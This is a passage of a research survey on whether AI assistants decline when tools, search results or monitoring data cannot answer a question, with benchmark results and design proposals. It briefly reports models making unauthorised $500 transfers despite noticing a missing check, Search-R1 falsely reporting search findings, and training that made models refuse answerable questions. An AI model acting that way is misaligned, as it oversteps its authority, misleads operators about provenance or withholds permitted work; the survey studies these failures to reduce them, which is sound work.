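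In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026), leading models passed this test 80.2% of the time on average, and openly available models passed 62.5% of the time. The leading models included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, which newer versions have since replaced. An average failure rate of one in five would still be high for an operations assistant, especially because access to unneeded tools can make answers less accurate.

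The irrelevance score measures only whether the model avoids an unwanted tool call. Any reply without a call passes, so a model that invents a memory reading scores as well as one that admits it has no tool.

*Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026) reports that, in the two benchmark categories it used, declining was the right choice for all 508 items with a single tool. A program trained on such data could learn to decline whenever it sees only one tool, without understanding what the tool does. Without those items, the study's best selector fell from 81.85% to 76.80% in balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on questions that need a call and questions that don't. Plain accuracy would have been misleading, because a program that declined everything would have been right 69% of the time on the full set.

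### Questions that almost fit

*When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025) tests what a model does instead of calling a tool. The full test has 3,652 questions, selected because they need live data, a database or some other tool, so any direct answer would be made up. For each question, the model could answer directly, call a tool, ask for missing information or say that it couldn't answer.

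The researchers made the unanswerable questions resemble ones the tool could answer. In one example, the assistant can search student records and the user asks for grades. This is close to the missing-field gap, since the right database exists but lacks the requested item. The Berkeley test often offers tools unrelated to the request, so the mismatch is easier to spot.

GPT-4o avoided a tool call on 83.8% of the Berkeley irrelevance items but chose the right kind of response on only 61.3% of a 300-question sample from *When2Call*. Some openly available models, including Qwen 2.5, often made no call but still rarely admitted that they couldn't answer. Instead, they answered directly or asked the user for details that wouldn't have helped. All the models in the study are now out of date, but a test that counts only calls still can't distinguish between not calling a tool and refusing to answer.

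Ross and colleagues suggest that training was partly responsible, because public training sets had many examples of calling a tool and few of declining. Adding examples of declining helped, but it also made a small model too cautious, and its score for correct calls fell from 57.9% to 51.7%. Training a slightly larger model on pairs of better and worse responses avoided this loss. The share of *When2Call* questions it handled correctly rose from 49.1% to 70.0%, and its score for correct calls stayed at about 62%.

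Training examples also have to resemble the hard cases. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes a small model that learned to decline when a tool was absent. This training did not help on the Berkeley items, where a tool with a plausible name is always present, and on the user-contributed items the model declined less often than before (66.4%, down from 74.4%). Training on near misses, in which a tool looked applicable but wasn't, raised the irrelevance score from 75.0% to 89.6%, which only returned the model to its level before any of this specialised training.

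*ToolBeHonest*, a 2024 benchmark by Zhang, Chen and colleagues, tests whether a model can tell if a task is solvable with a fixed list of tools before testing whether it can plan a solution. The leading models of that time scored only 37–45% at recognising unsolvable tasks, according to a summary in *AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The models never get to try the tools during the test.

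### Pairs of tasks that differ in one detail

A model can score well on unanswerable questions just by refusing often. Liu and colleagues prevent this by building 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair has a task the assistant should do and a copy with a single change to the request, the stored data or the tools that makes refusing or asking for clarification the right response. In one changed task, the user wants a briefing on an approved 2024 policy draft, but the registry gives the year as 2025.

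The main score, paired accuracy, counts a pair only if the model handles both versions correctly. A model that always acts scores zero, and so does one that always refuses. If a model ignored the difference and acted at random with probability *p*, it would get both versions right with probability

*p*(1 − *p*),

which is never more than 25%.

The tasks run in 42 simulated environments with 541 tools, which the models reach through MCP. Code checks whether the model took an action it should have avoided, and another model, GPT-5.4, judges the final reply. An explicit refusal or a request for clarification counts as correct, but stopping without an explanation doesn't.

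The researchers ran 17 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers, with one attempt per task. On average, the models handled 80.6% of the tasks they should do and 59.1% of those they should decline, and paired accuracy was 45.7%. These figures cover eight reasons to decline, including ambiguous requests and conflicting records, so they don't measure tool coverage alone.

The "insufficient tools" category is the closest to a missing function, and it was the easiest of the eight. The last column of the table includes only pairs in which the model completed the version it should do, so it measures whether the model recognises the gap separately from whether it can do the work.

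| Model | Paired accuracy, all categories | Paired accuracy, insufficient tools | Correct refusals, insufficient tools, where it could do the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.5% | 96.7% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 59.4% | 80.0% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.4% | 86.1% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% | 75.4% | 77.8% |
| GPT-5.1 | 40.6% | 40.5% | 46.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 36.9% | 55.6% | 57.2% |
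| GPT-4o | 33.0% | 38.0% | 47.5% |

Claude Opus 4.7 lost its points in this category on tasks it should have completed. Whenever it could complete a task with the right tools, it declined the version with insufficient tools. Each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a perfect score doesn't rule out occasional failures. GPT-5 scored 72.8% in paired accuracy on insufficient tools and GPT-5.1 scored lower, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at this.

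A model may also notice a gap and still go ahead. In some runs, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 acknowledged that a required checking tool was missing, then made unauthorised $500 transfers. Across all tasks that called for restraint, the models went ahead without any refusal in 19.7% of runs and stopped without a clear refusal in 17.8%. An assistant that can only read data can't transfer money, but if it stopped silently, its operator wouldn't get the reading or know why it was missing.

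These results are encouraging for cases where the needed function is missing. They don't apply to the other gaps in the server example, because an assistant can't tell from a tool list containing `get_disk_usage` that srv-77 is unmonitored.

### A classifier with an "unsupported" class

Developers can also separate deciding whether a tool covers the question from writing the answer. A classifier assigns the question to one of a fixed set of types, such as "CPU load", "disk use", "alerts" or "unsupported". Code then runs the matching tool, or refuses if the type is "unsupported". GE Vernova's assistant has eight query types and uses the model as the classifier when its phrase rules find no match.

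The classifier typically scores each question type and picks the highest, or "unsupported" if no score reaches a threshold. It fails when an unsupported question uses the vocabulary of a supported one. For example, "What will the CPU load of srv-12 be tomorrow?" looks like a CPU question, but it needs a forecast. An operator who asks a supported question in unusual words, such as "is srv-12 sweating?", may also get a false refusal.

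The measurements closest to this question come from checks that examine a tool call after the model proposes it and before the software runs it. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) shows why such a check can help. A user asked the small model Gemma-3-4B for the area of a triangle when the model's only tool calculated body-mass index. The model called the tool and entered the triangle's height as a person's height.

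*T-Lens* reads the numbers inside the model just before it writes the call. Its designers used words such as "irrelevant" and "unsupported", and their opposites, to find patterns in those numbers that correspond to a poorly fitting tool. For each call the method calculates

*s* = *z*(*u*) + *z*(*a*) + *z*(*e*),

where *u* measures signs of uncertainty inside the model, *a* measures signs that the tool doesn't apply, and *e* measures how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words. The function *z* puts the three on the same scale. If *s* is above a threshold, the software withholds the call.

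The researchers tested this on the Berkeley items with 14 configurations of openly available models. With the threshold set to block 5% of necessary calls, the method stopped 52% of inappropriate ones. The spread of next-word probabilities alone stopped 35%. A classifier trained on labelled examples, the closest equivalent to an "unsupported" class, stopped 56%.

The harm from blocking 5% of necessary calls depends on how often users ask questions that no tool covers. Suppose a model proposes 1,000 calls and 100 of them are inappropriate. The check would stop 52 of those and also block 45 of the 900 necessary calls. If only 20 of the 1,000 were inappropriate, it would stop about 10 and block 49 necessary ones, so most of its refusals would be mistaken.

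The threshold may also be wrong for real users. When Malagnino and colleagues set it on questions written by experts and applied it to questions from users, it blocked 18.8% of necessary calls instead of 5%. A developer would need to set it again with questions from the assistant's own operators. The method also needs access to the numbers inside the model, which companies don't normally provide for models they offer only as a service.

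A second model can review the proposed call without that access. *Reinforced Agent* (2026) reports that a reviewer raised the Berkeley irrelevance score from 84.9% to 89.6%, and to 91.0% with a different reviewer and revised instructions. At first, the reviewer rejected some valid calls as "incomplete" because they contained no results, although the software had not run them yet. Each review also adds a model call and a delay.

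### Checking fields and access in code

Code can close part of the gap that the model leaves. To check for a missing field, the assistant can work in three steps:

1. The model turns the question into a short structured request, such as server "srv-12" and quantity "CPU load per program".
2. Code compares the quantity with the fields in each tool's output schema.
3. If no field matches, code refuses the request before any call runs, and names the missing field.

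The comparison in step 2 is exact, but step 1 still depends on the model. If the model shortens "CPU load per program" to "CPU load", the check will pass and the assistant will return the total load. Field names in the schema may also be unclear. For example, `usage_pct` could hold a processor, memory or disk percentage. MCP does not require tools to declare an output schema, and a declared field can still arrive empty.

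The system also needs to check whether both the user and the assistant have access to the named server. Without this check, the assistant learns that access is blocked only when it gets a "permission denied" error, and Kaynar and colleagues found that models sometimes fabricate an answer after such an error. The check can be wrong if its copy of the access rules is out of date, so it is safest to check first and still treat a later denial as final for that server, so that the model doesn't search for a substitute.

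### A list of what is monitored

To recognise that srv-77 has no readings, an assistant needs a machine-readable list of systems. Each entry should give the server's name, its other names, whether monitoring software is installed, which measurements it sends, and when it last reported. Code looks up the server in the question before the model writes anything, and there are four possible results:

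- The name isn't on the list, so the assistant asks the operator to check it.
- The server is on the list but unmonitored, so the assistant reports that no reading exists.
- The server is monitored but hasn't reported recently, so the assistant gives the time of its last report and no current value.
- The server is monitored and reporting, so the assistant calls the tool.

For questions about a whole group of servers, code can compare the number in the group with the number that report data. This is how the assistant in the example would know to mention the 12 unmonitored servers.

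The method depends on an accurate list. If someone adds a server without recording it, the assistant will leave it out of both numbers and report full coverage. A list updated by hand may also show monitoring as installed months after the software stopped working, so the time of the last report matters.

### Telemetry that states its own coverage

An empty alert list may mean that the servers are healthy, that nobody is monitoring them, or that their records were lost in transit. Ordinary monitoring data is often not enough to tell which. *Agent-Native Telemetry* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a format in which telemetry, the measurements and event records that systems send out, includes evidence of its own completeness.

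Each program numbers the records it sends, groups them into batches and signs each batch. Each batch also contains a fingerprint of the previous one, so a missing or altered batch breaks the chain. A collector checks and stores the batches, and regularly saves the latest number in a separate place. When an assistant asks about a period, code checks the stored records and attaches one of four labels: "complete", "gap", "truncated" or "tampered".

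Suppose srv-12 sent records 400 to 480 last night. If records 431 to 436 are missing, the label is "gap". If the stored records end at 470, the chain has no break, but the separately saved number shows that ten more should exist, so the label is "truncated". In either case, the assistant can't conclude from an empty search that nothing happened.

The proposal also requires a formal statement of what the instrumentation observes:

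Ω = (*P*, *S*, *B*, *C*, Δ).

Here *P* is the set of programs allowed to send records, *S* the types of record they send, *B* the known blind spots, *C* the way related events are linked across systems, and Δ the possible difference between their clocks. He and Yu prove that if the records for a query are complete and the search finds no matching event, then the instrumentation described by Ω observed and accepted no such event during the period the query covers.

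This doesn't prove that no such event occurred. If srv-77 isn't in *P*, a "complete" label doesn't cover it. *B* can list only known blind spots, and a program that never records an error leaves no gap in the numbering. The format detects lost records by itself, but it needs an accurate list of monitored systems to reveal an unmonitored one.

He and Yu tested the format on a simulated hotel-booking service and an online shop, using 2024 models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In 60 trials, the model had to judge whether a healthy service had suffered a fault while a neighbouring one was failing. The models wrongly suspected the healthy service 26.7% of the time with conventional monitoring data and never with the new format. In another 30 trials, the researchers deliberately dropped data, and the code labelled 28 cases "gap" and two "truncated".

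The 60 trials measured false suspicion, the opposite error from declaring an unmonitored system healthy. The new format also changed how the data looked and added a map of connections between services, so the coverage label alone may not explain the improvement. The 30 trials are better evidence that code can detect lost records, but He and Yu report only the labels, not whether the models refused to call the system healthy. Neither set of trials included a service that nobody monitored.

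## Do models stop when a search finds no answer?

When a search turns up nothing useful, most models answer anyway, either from a passage that looks close enough or from memory. Some refuse almost every time if the search tool reports that it found nothing, but ordinary search tools don't report this. Two of the strongest models in an October 2026 experiment mostly answered even when the tool reported finding nothing.

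### Why a failed search looks like a successful one

A document search tool scores the passages in its index by how well they match the query and returns the top few, often five. In a keyword search, a passage scores higher if it contains more of the query's words, and rare words count for more. The scores rank passages against each other but don't measure whether any passage contains the answer.

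Suppose an engineer asks for the maximum safe temperature of pump P-7, whose manual is not in the index. The tool still returns five passages, perhaps from the manuals for P-5 and P-8. They use the right vocabulary and units, and may well include a temperature. The result has the same form and "ok" status as it would if the P-7 manual were in the index.

An exact lookup avoids this problem. If a database has no row for srv-77, a query for that name returns no rows instead of the row for srv-78. The empty result may still be ambiguous, but it doesn't give the model the value for a similar name.

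### Sufficient context

*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) offers a precise way to describe a search that finds no answer. A question and the text returned by the search have sufficient context if there is a plausible answer to the question given the information in the text. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can apply it while an assistant is running.

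The text "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient for answering which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the text becomes sufficient. Likewise, a report that srv-12 was at 87% load last Tuesday is insufficient for a question about its load now. The definition allows false text to be sufficient. A manual with a misprinted temperature limit is sufficient for a question about that limit, even though the answer would be wrong.

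Joren and colleagues were the first to document that retrieved text can make a model less willing to refuse, a pattern that later experiments examined more closely. They sorted questions from three public test sets using Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model that had agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 84.1% of questions without retrieved text and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusal rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o's fell only from 34.4% to 31.2%. All the models they studied are now out of date.

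Joren and colleagues decided against refusing every question with insufficient context because the leading models answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Some of those answers came from training, while others were correct guesses on yes/no questions or filled a gap between two fragments. The researchers instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence and withheld answers that scored below a threshold. This raised the share of correct answers among those given by 2–10%. Their objection to always refusing is weaker for an assistant that may state only what its tools return, since a correct answer without support also breaks that rule.

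### Searching can undo a correct refusal

In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) tested nine models with and without a search tool on 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable. With search, the models answered 68.8% of the answerable questions correctly, up from 55.5% without it. But they declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%.

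Whether models decline to answer seems to depend heavily on the content of the search results. The researchers had a model label each retrieved document according to whether it supported an answer or indicated that none existed. The six models in this analysis declined unanswerable questions about 89–99% of the time when every labelled document indicated that no answer existed, and 16–20% of the time when every one appeared to support an answer. The two groups contained different questions, so the documents may not explain the whole gap.

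Helpful documents, which record that information is unknown or missing, made up only 13–22% of the search results for unanswerable questions, because people seldom write down what they don't know. A plant's archive may likewise contain hundreds of pump manuals but no page recording that the P-7 manual is missing. When Xie and colleagues added ten artificial documents of this kind for each question, correct refusals rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the additions ranked too low in the results. Changes to the prompt, such as adding examples of good refusals, raised correct refusals by 10 to 13 points and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points.

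Questions that take several steps are harder still. An operator might ask who is on call for the team that owns the server behind last night's outage. If nobody has identified that server, the question has no answer yet, but the assistant can still find many teams and duty rosters. In *HopRefusalBench*, Xie, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 889 questions in which a step similarly has no answer, and gave ten models up to eight Wikipedia searches per question. The prompt contained no instruction about refusing.

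The best model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, declined for the right reason on 42.9% of the questions. All ten models also took the test without search. With search, they failed to correctly decline 20.4% to 67.3% of the questions they had correctly declined without it, depending on the model. Search corrected only 4.2% to 16.9% of their other responses.

GPT-5.4 answered 72.7% of the questions as though they were answerable. Qwen3.6-27B did this much less often, but on 54.8% of the questions it used all eight searches and never gave a final reply, so its low rate of invented answers did not mean that it refused well. GPT-5.4 declined 38.5% of the questions whose last step was unanswerable, but only 7.8% of those where the unanswerable step came in the middle and a plausible next step followed it.

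When the models declined, they gave the right reason 84.7–98.4% of the time, so the difficulty lay in deciding to stop. However, the questions had false premises, missing details or answers that nobody knows. An operator's well-formed question about a record missing from the index may be easier or harder to decline.

### What a null message changes

If documents rarely reveal that an answer is missing, the search tool can report this itself. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) tested this by letting a search tool return a null message instead of passages.

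They used an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and took 257 questions from Natural Questions and 300 from HotpotQA, whose questions require linked facts. They ran each question twice, once with the full index and once with software hiding the articles that supported the answer (about 30 passages per question) and any other passage that contained the answer's wording. The next-best passages replaced the hidden ones, so the models could not detect the removal from a shorter list of results. The researchers scanned all 266,969 passages that the models saw in the runs with hidden passages and found none with an accepted answer, so a model that answered correctly had to be using its memory.

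Of 2,837 candidate questions from Natural Questions, 257 passed checks that the full index could answer them and that the hole in the index removed the answer. The results therefore cover short factual questions with one main source, as many questions about equipment are.

The study tested seven models as their developers had released them. The tool's description did not mention null messages. Except for Search-R1, which kept its own prompt, every model already had a system prompt with an instruction to write "unknown" if it could not answer. The main runs simulated a perfect detector by returning the null message for every search on a question known to have a hole.

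The researchers compared five wordings. The percentages are the average share of unanswerable questions that Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-32B and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined.

| What the tool returned | Declined |
|---|---|
| Five irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| The same passages after a warning of low confidence | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| Only the code `NULL_RESULT` | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation that the search found nothing reliable and the index may lack the information | 83.7% |
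| The code, the explanation, and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

With the explanation, wrong answers from these three models fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. Nearly every additional refusal therefore replaced a wrong answer.

The warning did almost nothing because the models could still use the passages. With the ordinary tool, 65% of their wrong answers repeated words from an irrelevant passage. Most of the improvement came from removing the passages, since even an empty list raised refusals to 79.4%. This gives builders of assistants a reason to withhold doubtful passages instead of adding a warning to them.

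The message's wording mattered most for Claude Haiku 4.5, which declined 25.3% of the time on Natural Questions after the bare code, 34.2% after the explanation and 69.6% after the advice. Advice also reduced the number of searches. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-8B averaged 4.1 searches when it received only the explanation, apparently rephrasing a query that could not succeed, and 1.7 when the message suggested "unknown" as an alternative.

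The models in this average differed widely. The next table shows the share of unanswerable questions that each model declined, averaged over the two sets. The prompt rule was one extra sentence in the system prompt telling the model to answer "unknown" rather than guess if the search results contained no supporting evidence.

| Model | Ordinary search | Ordinary search and prompt rule | Null message with explanation | Null message with advice |
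|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 31% | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14% | 19% | 94% | 97% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 28% | 36% | 57% | 81% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1% | 21% | 4% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 2% | 14% | 3% | 5% |
| Search-R1 | 0% | Not run | 1% | 5% |

The seventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, took only some of the tests. With the explanation, it declined 7.4% of the Natural Questions set and 21.0% of the HotpotQA set.

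### Why the strongest models kept answering

The average for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 rose only from 1.4% to 3.2%. They answered from memory instead. After the null message with the explanation, they correctly answered 39% of the questions whose correct answer no passage supported, and incorrectly answered about 43%. The scoring matched strings of text, so it may have counted some correct answers as wrong.

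It would be too harsh to call this disobedience, because nothing in these instructions forbade answering from memory. According to the null message, the index might lack the information, and the prompt asked for "unknown" only if the model could not answer. A model that remembers who won a cricket final can answer. When the prompt rule did forbid this, refusals by the two models rose to 17.3% on average, but they still answered most of the questions without evidence.

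On the Natural Questions set, the rule cut the share of questions Opus 5.5 answered correctly from memory from 41.6% to 22.2%, but the share it answered wrongly fell only from 52.9% to 50.6%. Most of the questions the model newly declined were ones it could answer correctly. Declining them complies with the rule, but an operator still gets nearly as many wrong answers as before. Combining the prompt rule with the null message might work better, but Chandradevan and colleagues tested that combination only on the two Qwen models, which already declined almost everything.

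Search-R1 is a small model that other researchers had trained to search. Null messages made it search more, from 2.9 to 4.6 times per question on one set and from 3.5 to 5.2 on the other, but it still answered afterward. In 72% of the runs that ended in a wrong answer after null messages, its written reasoning reported a finding that no search had returned. After four null messages and no other results, it wrote that it had "found out" that the father of Laertes was Polonius, which is true of the character in *Hamlet* but did not come from a search. For an assistant whose operators rely on provenance, a false report of a search is worse than an unsupported answer because it leads readers to believe that the answer was checked.

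### Detecting a miss

In the main runs, the software had advance information about which searches would fail. A real search tool has to detect failures from the results, and the detectors that Chandradevan and colleagues tried were much less reliable than that advance information.

The simplest detector is a small statistical model that uses only the scores of the returned passages, such as the gap between the best score and the rest. It adds almost no delay. A second kind uses a reranker, a separate model that reads each passage together with the query and scores the match. The detector reports a miss if even the best passage scores poorly. The strictest detector uses a language model to judge whether each passage could support an answer. It drops those that can't and returns a null message if none remains.

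A detector's recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it sends at least one null message, and its false refusal rate here is the share of answerable questions on which it does so. If operators ask 1,000 questions and 100 have no answer in the index, then at the rates measured for Qwen3-8B on the Natural Questions set, the strict judge catches about 61 of the 100 (61.1%) and wrongly sends a null message on about 256 of the other 900 (28.4%). The score-based detector catches 16 (16.0%) and wrongly sends one on about 49 (5.4%).

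| Detector | Caught, out of 100 unanswerable | Wrongly flagged, out of 900 answerable | Measured accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 31.5% |
| Scores only | 16 | 49 | 31.1% |
| Reranker, cautious setting | 26 | 39 | 31.5% |
| Reranker, looser setting | 46 | 74 | 30.7% |
| Strict judge | 61 | 256 | 30.4% |

With the strict judge, about four out of five questions that trigger a null message are therefore answerable. Yet the model's accuracy on answerable questions fell only from 31.5% to 30.4%. If the false null messages had occurred at random and had always kept the model from answering correctly, accuracy would have dropped to about 22.6% (31.5% × 0.716). Many of them must have occurred on questions the model would have got wrong anyway, or the model must have recovered with another search. Dropping irrelevant passages may also have helped.

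False messages may do more harm to a better assistant. Qwen3-8B was right on fewer than a third of the answerable questions, so a false message often came on a question it would have got wrong anyway. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right on 54.0% of the HotpotQA questions with the ordinary tool. The strict judge sent it at least one false message on 51.7% of them, and its accuracy fell to 45.3%. An assistant that normally finds the right manual page nine times out of ten would have more correct answers to lose.

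For models that respond to null messages, the detector's recall limits the benefit. With Qwen3-8B, refusals rose roughly in line with recall whichever detector sent the messages, so a builder could measure a new detector's recall and estimate its effect before connecting it to the assistant. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, even a perfect detector changed little.

### When the wrong passage looks right

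A detector that checks whether the text is sufficient to answer a question will let through a passage that gives a wrong answer. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, measured how models handle such passages. Setiawan gave three small models the same questions with different sets of five passages. In one version, the supporting passage was missing. In another, software had replaced the answer in that passage with a false one, such as a different singer's name. The other four passages did not contain the answer.

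The models were told to decline if the text did not contain enough information. They answered at most 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but 41.6% on average when the altered passage was present, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted name. Asking the models to reason first about whether the text was sufficient reduced the answer rate only to 37.8%. The instruction worked as written, because the altered passage did contain enough information to answer, even though that information was false.

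Setiawan then compared each answer with the model's answer without any passages, and withheld it if the two conflicted. The models now answered only 13.3% of the misleading cases. But with five good passages, they also withheld 49.8% of the answers they had previously got right. A different check, in which another model looked for contradictions between the passages and the remembered answer, reduced that figure to 31.0% and gave about the same protection against misleading cases.

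Neither check would help with a live reading, because both compare the text with the model's memory. If the model has no confident answer from memory, the checks accept whatever the passage supports. For example, the small model Phi-4-mini had no answer from memory 95% of the time on HotpotQA questions, and the conflict check lowered the share of misleading cases it answered only from 13.6% to 13.0%. A model has no memory of the load on srv-prod-19c, so neither check could detect that a passage described the wrong server. Comparing the server name and date in code would be a better safeguard.

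### Training search models to refuse

Search-R1's behaviour follows from its training with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. A correct answer scored 1 and anything else scored 0. If the model has probability *p* of guessing correctly, a guess scores *p* on average and a refusal scores 0, so guessing is never worse than refusing.

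In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model that had not yet learned to search, giving it a fixed reward *r* for refusing. Under this scheme, answering has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model's chance of being correct, *p*, is greater than *r*. With *r* set at just 0.05, the model came to refuse 99.9% of questions and answered none correctly. Refusing takes one step and always earns the reward, while a successful search takes many steps that the model has yet to learn.

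A model first trained on 5,000 examples of good searches did not collapse in this way. With a fixed reward of 0.4, the share of its answers that were correct rose from 55.9% to 70.8%. But it refused a third of the questions, and the share of all questions it answered correctly fell from 55.2% to 46.9%.

The researchers' own method sets a separate reward for each training question. They first measure how often an earlier version of the model answers the question correctly, and use this as *p*, with a minimum of 0.05. The basic reward for refusing is

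*r* = 1 − *p<sup>γ</sup>*,

where *γ*, which they call the courage factor, lies between 0 and 1. With *γ* = 0.2, refusing a question that the model gets right half the time earns about 0.13, and refusing one that it gets right a tenth of the time earns about 0.37. The software then lowers the reward if the model is refusing more often than expected across a batch of questions, and raises it if the model is refusing less often.

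With this setting, 66.2% of the model's answers were correct, compared with 55.9% without a refusal reward. It answered 52.9% of all questions correctly, down from 55.2%. This is a better trade-off than with the fixed reward, but about a third of the answers were still wrong, partly because the formula favors answering over refusing once *p* exceeds about one in four (*p* > 1 − *p*<sup>0.2</sup>, ignoring the batch adjustment). Someone training an assistant for a control room would want a much higher threshold. Setting *γ* = 1 raises it to one in two. With that setting, 73.8% of the answers were correct, but the model answered only 45.8% of all questions correctly.

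Other ways of training models to refuse have made them decline more questions they should have answered. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model whose developers had trained it to decline when documents don't support an answer. It correctly declined 89.3% of unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

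### How far public trivia predicts behaviour on live data

Most of these experiments ask about facts on Wikipedia, which the models have probably read. This makes a test of refusal harder to interpret, because a model can ignore a failed search and still answer correctly from memory. Memory can't supply live data such as the current position of a valve. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) shows that memory is rarely enough for difficult questions, even about public material. On 366 such questions, agents that retrieved the key evidence were right 73.8% of the time, and agents that missed it were right 2.2% of the time.

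It is therefore unclear what Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 would do without a remembered answer. They might refuse because they would have nothing to offer, or they might invent a reading. Invention is plausible because both models gave wrong answers to more than 40% of the trivia questions after a null message. However, when Sethi and colleagues asked an older Gemini model for records from fictional private systems, it never responded dishonestly to an explicit error. Chandradevan and colleagues list private data among the cases in which both detectors and models may behave differently.

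Thakur and colleagues came closer to testing models on private data by asking about things too new for the models to know. They built a search index from the *Minecraft* game's wiki as it stood on 31 March 2025, then wrote 300 questions about items that were added to the wiki later and 700 whose answers were in the old pages. One question was how much protection copper horse armor gives. The old pages describe only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor, so a search returns related text that lacks the answer.

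Across 27 models, some tested both with and without extended reasoning, the average rate of correct refusal rose from 17.1% without search to 56.4% after one search. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues found that search made models less willing to refuse, probably because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. A question about the president in 2075 is clearly unanswerable before any search, but one about copper armor looks ordinary until the results list every armor except copper. Questions about a plant's equipment mostly look ordinary too, so the 27-model result is probably the better guide for them.

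When the models could run up to two more rounds of searches, correct refusals fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions hardly changed (68.5% to 69.3%). In one case, after one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called a Sulfur Cube. After searching further, it found a passage about Magma Cubes and answered from that. An operations assistant that kept searching in the same way could report one pump's limits as another's.

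Many models also answered that the item did not exist. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor was not a recognised item and would therefore provide no protection. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure, because old pages can't show that something doesn't exist today. An assistant in a data centre could make the same mistake by telling an engineer that there is no server called srv-201, when someone installed it yesterday and the index dates from last week. A null message should therefore describe the search, for example "no record found in the index of 1 December", and leave open whether the server exists.

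Private questions also differ in how much a model can guess. It has no basis for guessing the balance of a fictional account, but it can guess a common database's port from the usual one, or a bearing's temperature from the typical one. A model may be more likely to guess when it can draw on such general facts, and neither Wikipedia questions nor invented account numbers test this. *EARS* (2026) also warns that artificially altered questions may not reflect real requests or the particular limits of the system answering them.

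A team that runs an assistant can measure this by repeating the October experiment on its own documents. It would collect real questions from operators, run each one with the full index and again with the supporting records hidden, and count correct answers, wrong answers and refusals in both versions. Hiding records from a test copy takes little work, and the results would apply to the team's own model, prompt and search tool.

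## How can each statement be traced to a tool result?

Software can compare each statement in an answer with the tool results before an operator sees the answer. This catches invented values. It also catches values attached to the wrong machine if the results are clearly labeled. It can't catch missing data unless the tool results record that something is missing.

A full check has five steps:

1. Split the draft answer into claims that each state one fact.
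2. Find the tool result that should support each claim.
3. Confirm that the value, the system it describes, the unit and the time agree with that result.
4. Repeat any calculation, such as a total or an average, from the returned data.
5. Pass the claim, correct it from the tool result, or withhold it.

### Four claims about three hosts and a log

Suppose an operator asks for the load on hosts A, B and C and the number of errors in last night's log. The tools return 91% for A, 34% for B, nothing for C, and the first half of the log, which contains 120 errors. The model drafts an answer with the four claims in this table.

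| Claim in the draft | Does the value appear in any result? | Does it match the result for that system? | Right outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is at 91% | Yes | Yes | Pass |
| B is at 91% | Yes, but for A | No, B is at 34% | Correct to 34% |
| C is at 40% | No | There is no result for C | Withhold |
| The log holds 120 errors | Yes | Yes | Limit the claim to the first half |

Simple value matching catches only the claim about C. Comparing each value with the result for the named host also catches the claim about B. Neither check catches the error count. Recounting the same half of the log doesn't help, just as recomputing the total didn't expose the half-read sales file. A field that records how many lines the tool sent, here 5,000 of 10,000, would reveal the gap.

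Some checks are weaker than value matching. The grounding check in Kaynar and colleagues' monitor would pass C's 40% because A's 91% is correct, and Grid-Mind's number check would pass all four claims.

The more data the tools return, the more often a wrong number matches something by chance. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by AI agents, the value 0.1000 appears 24 times in one agent's files, and the closest match is a configuration setting, not the reported result. The study's checker therefore scores how well the words around a value identify it, then repeats the scoring with made-up values in the same sentence. If the made-up values match about as well, the original match is weak evidence that the value came from the files.

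*NumTrace* (2026) uses the term "binding check" for checking that a number matches the right entity, period, unit and scope. In one example, a model reported that the investment group Point72 held 256 shares of a company. It had copied the number correctly, but from the row for one member of the group. The group's total was 2,854,645. Calculations can fail in the same way, so the check has to cover their inputs as well as the arithmetic. If a model is averaging A's 91% and B's 34% but uses A's figure twice, it correctly calculates 91%, but the answer should be 62.5%.

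A model can help find the supporting result if code then checks its work. In *FinVerify* (2026), a model copies a passage from the evidence for each number and records its period, unit and entity. Code discards the passage if it doesn't appear in the evidence or doesn't contain the number, so an invented quotation can't support a claim. The model may still record the wrong period or unit for a genuine passage.

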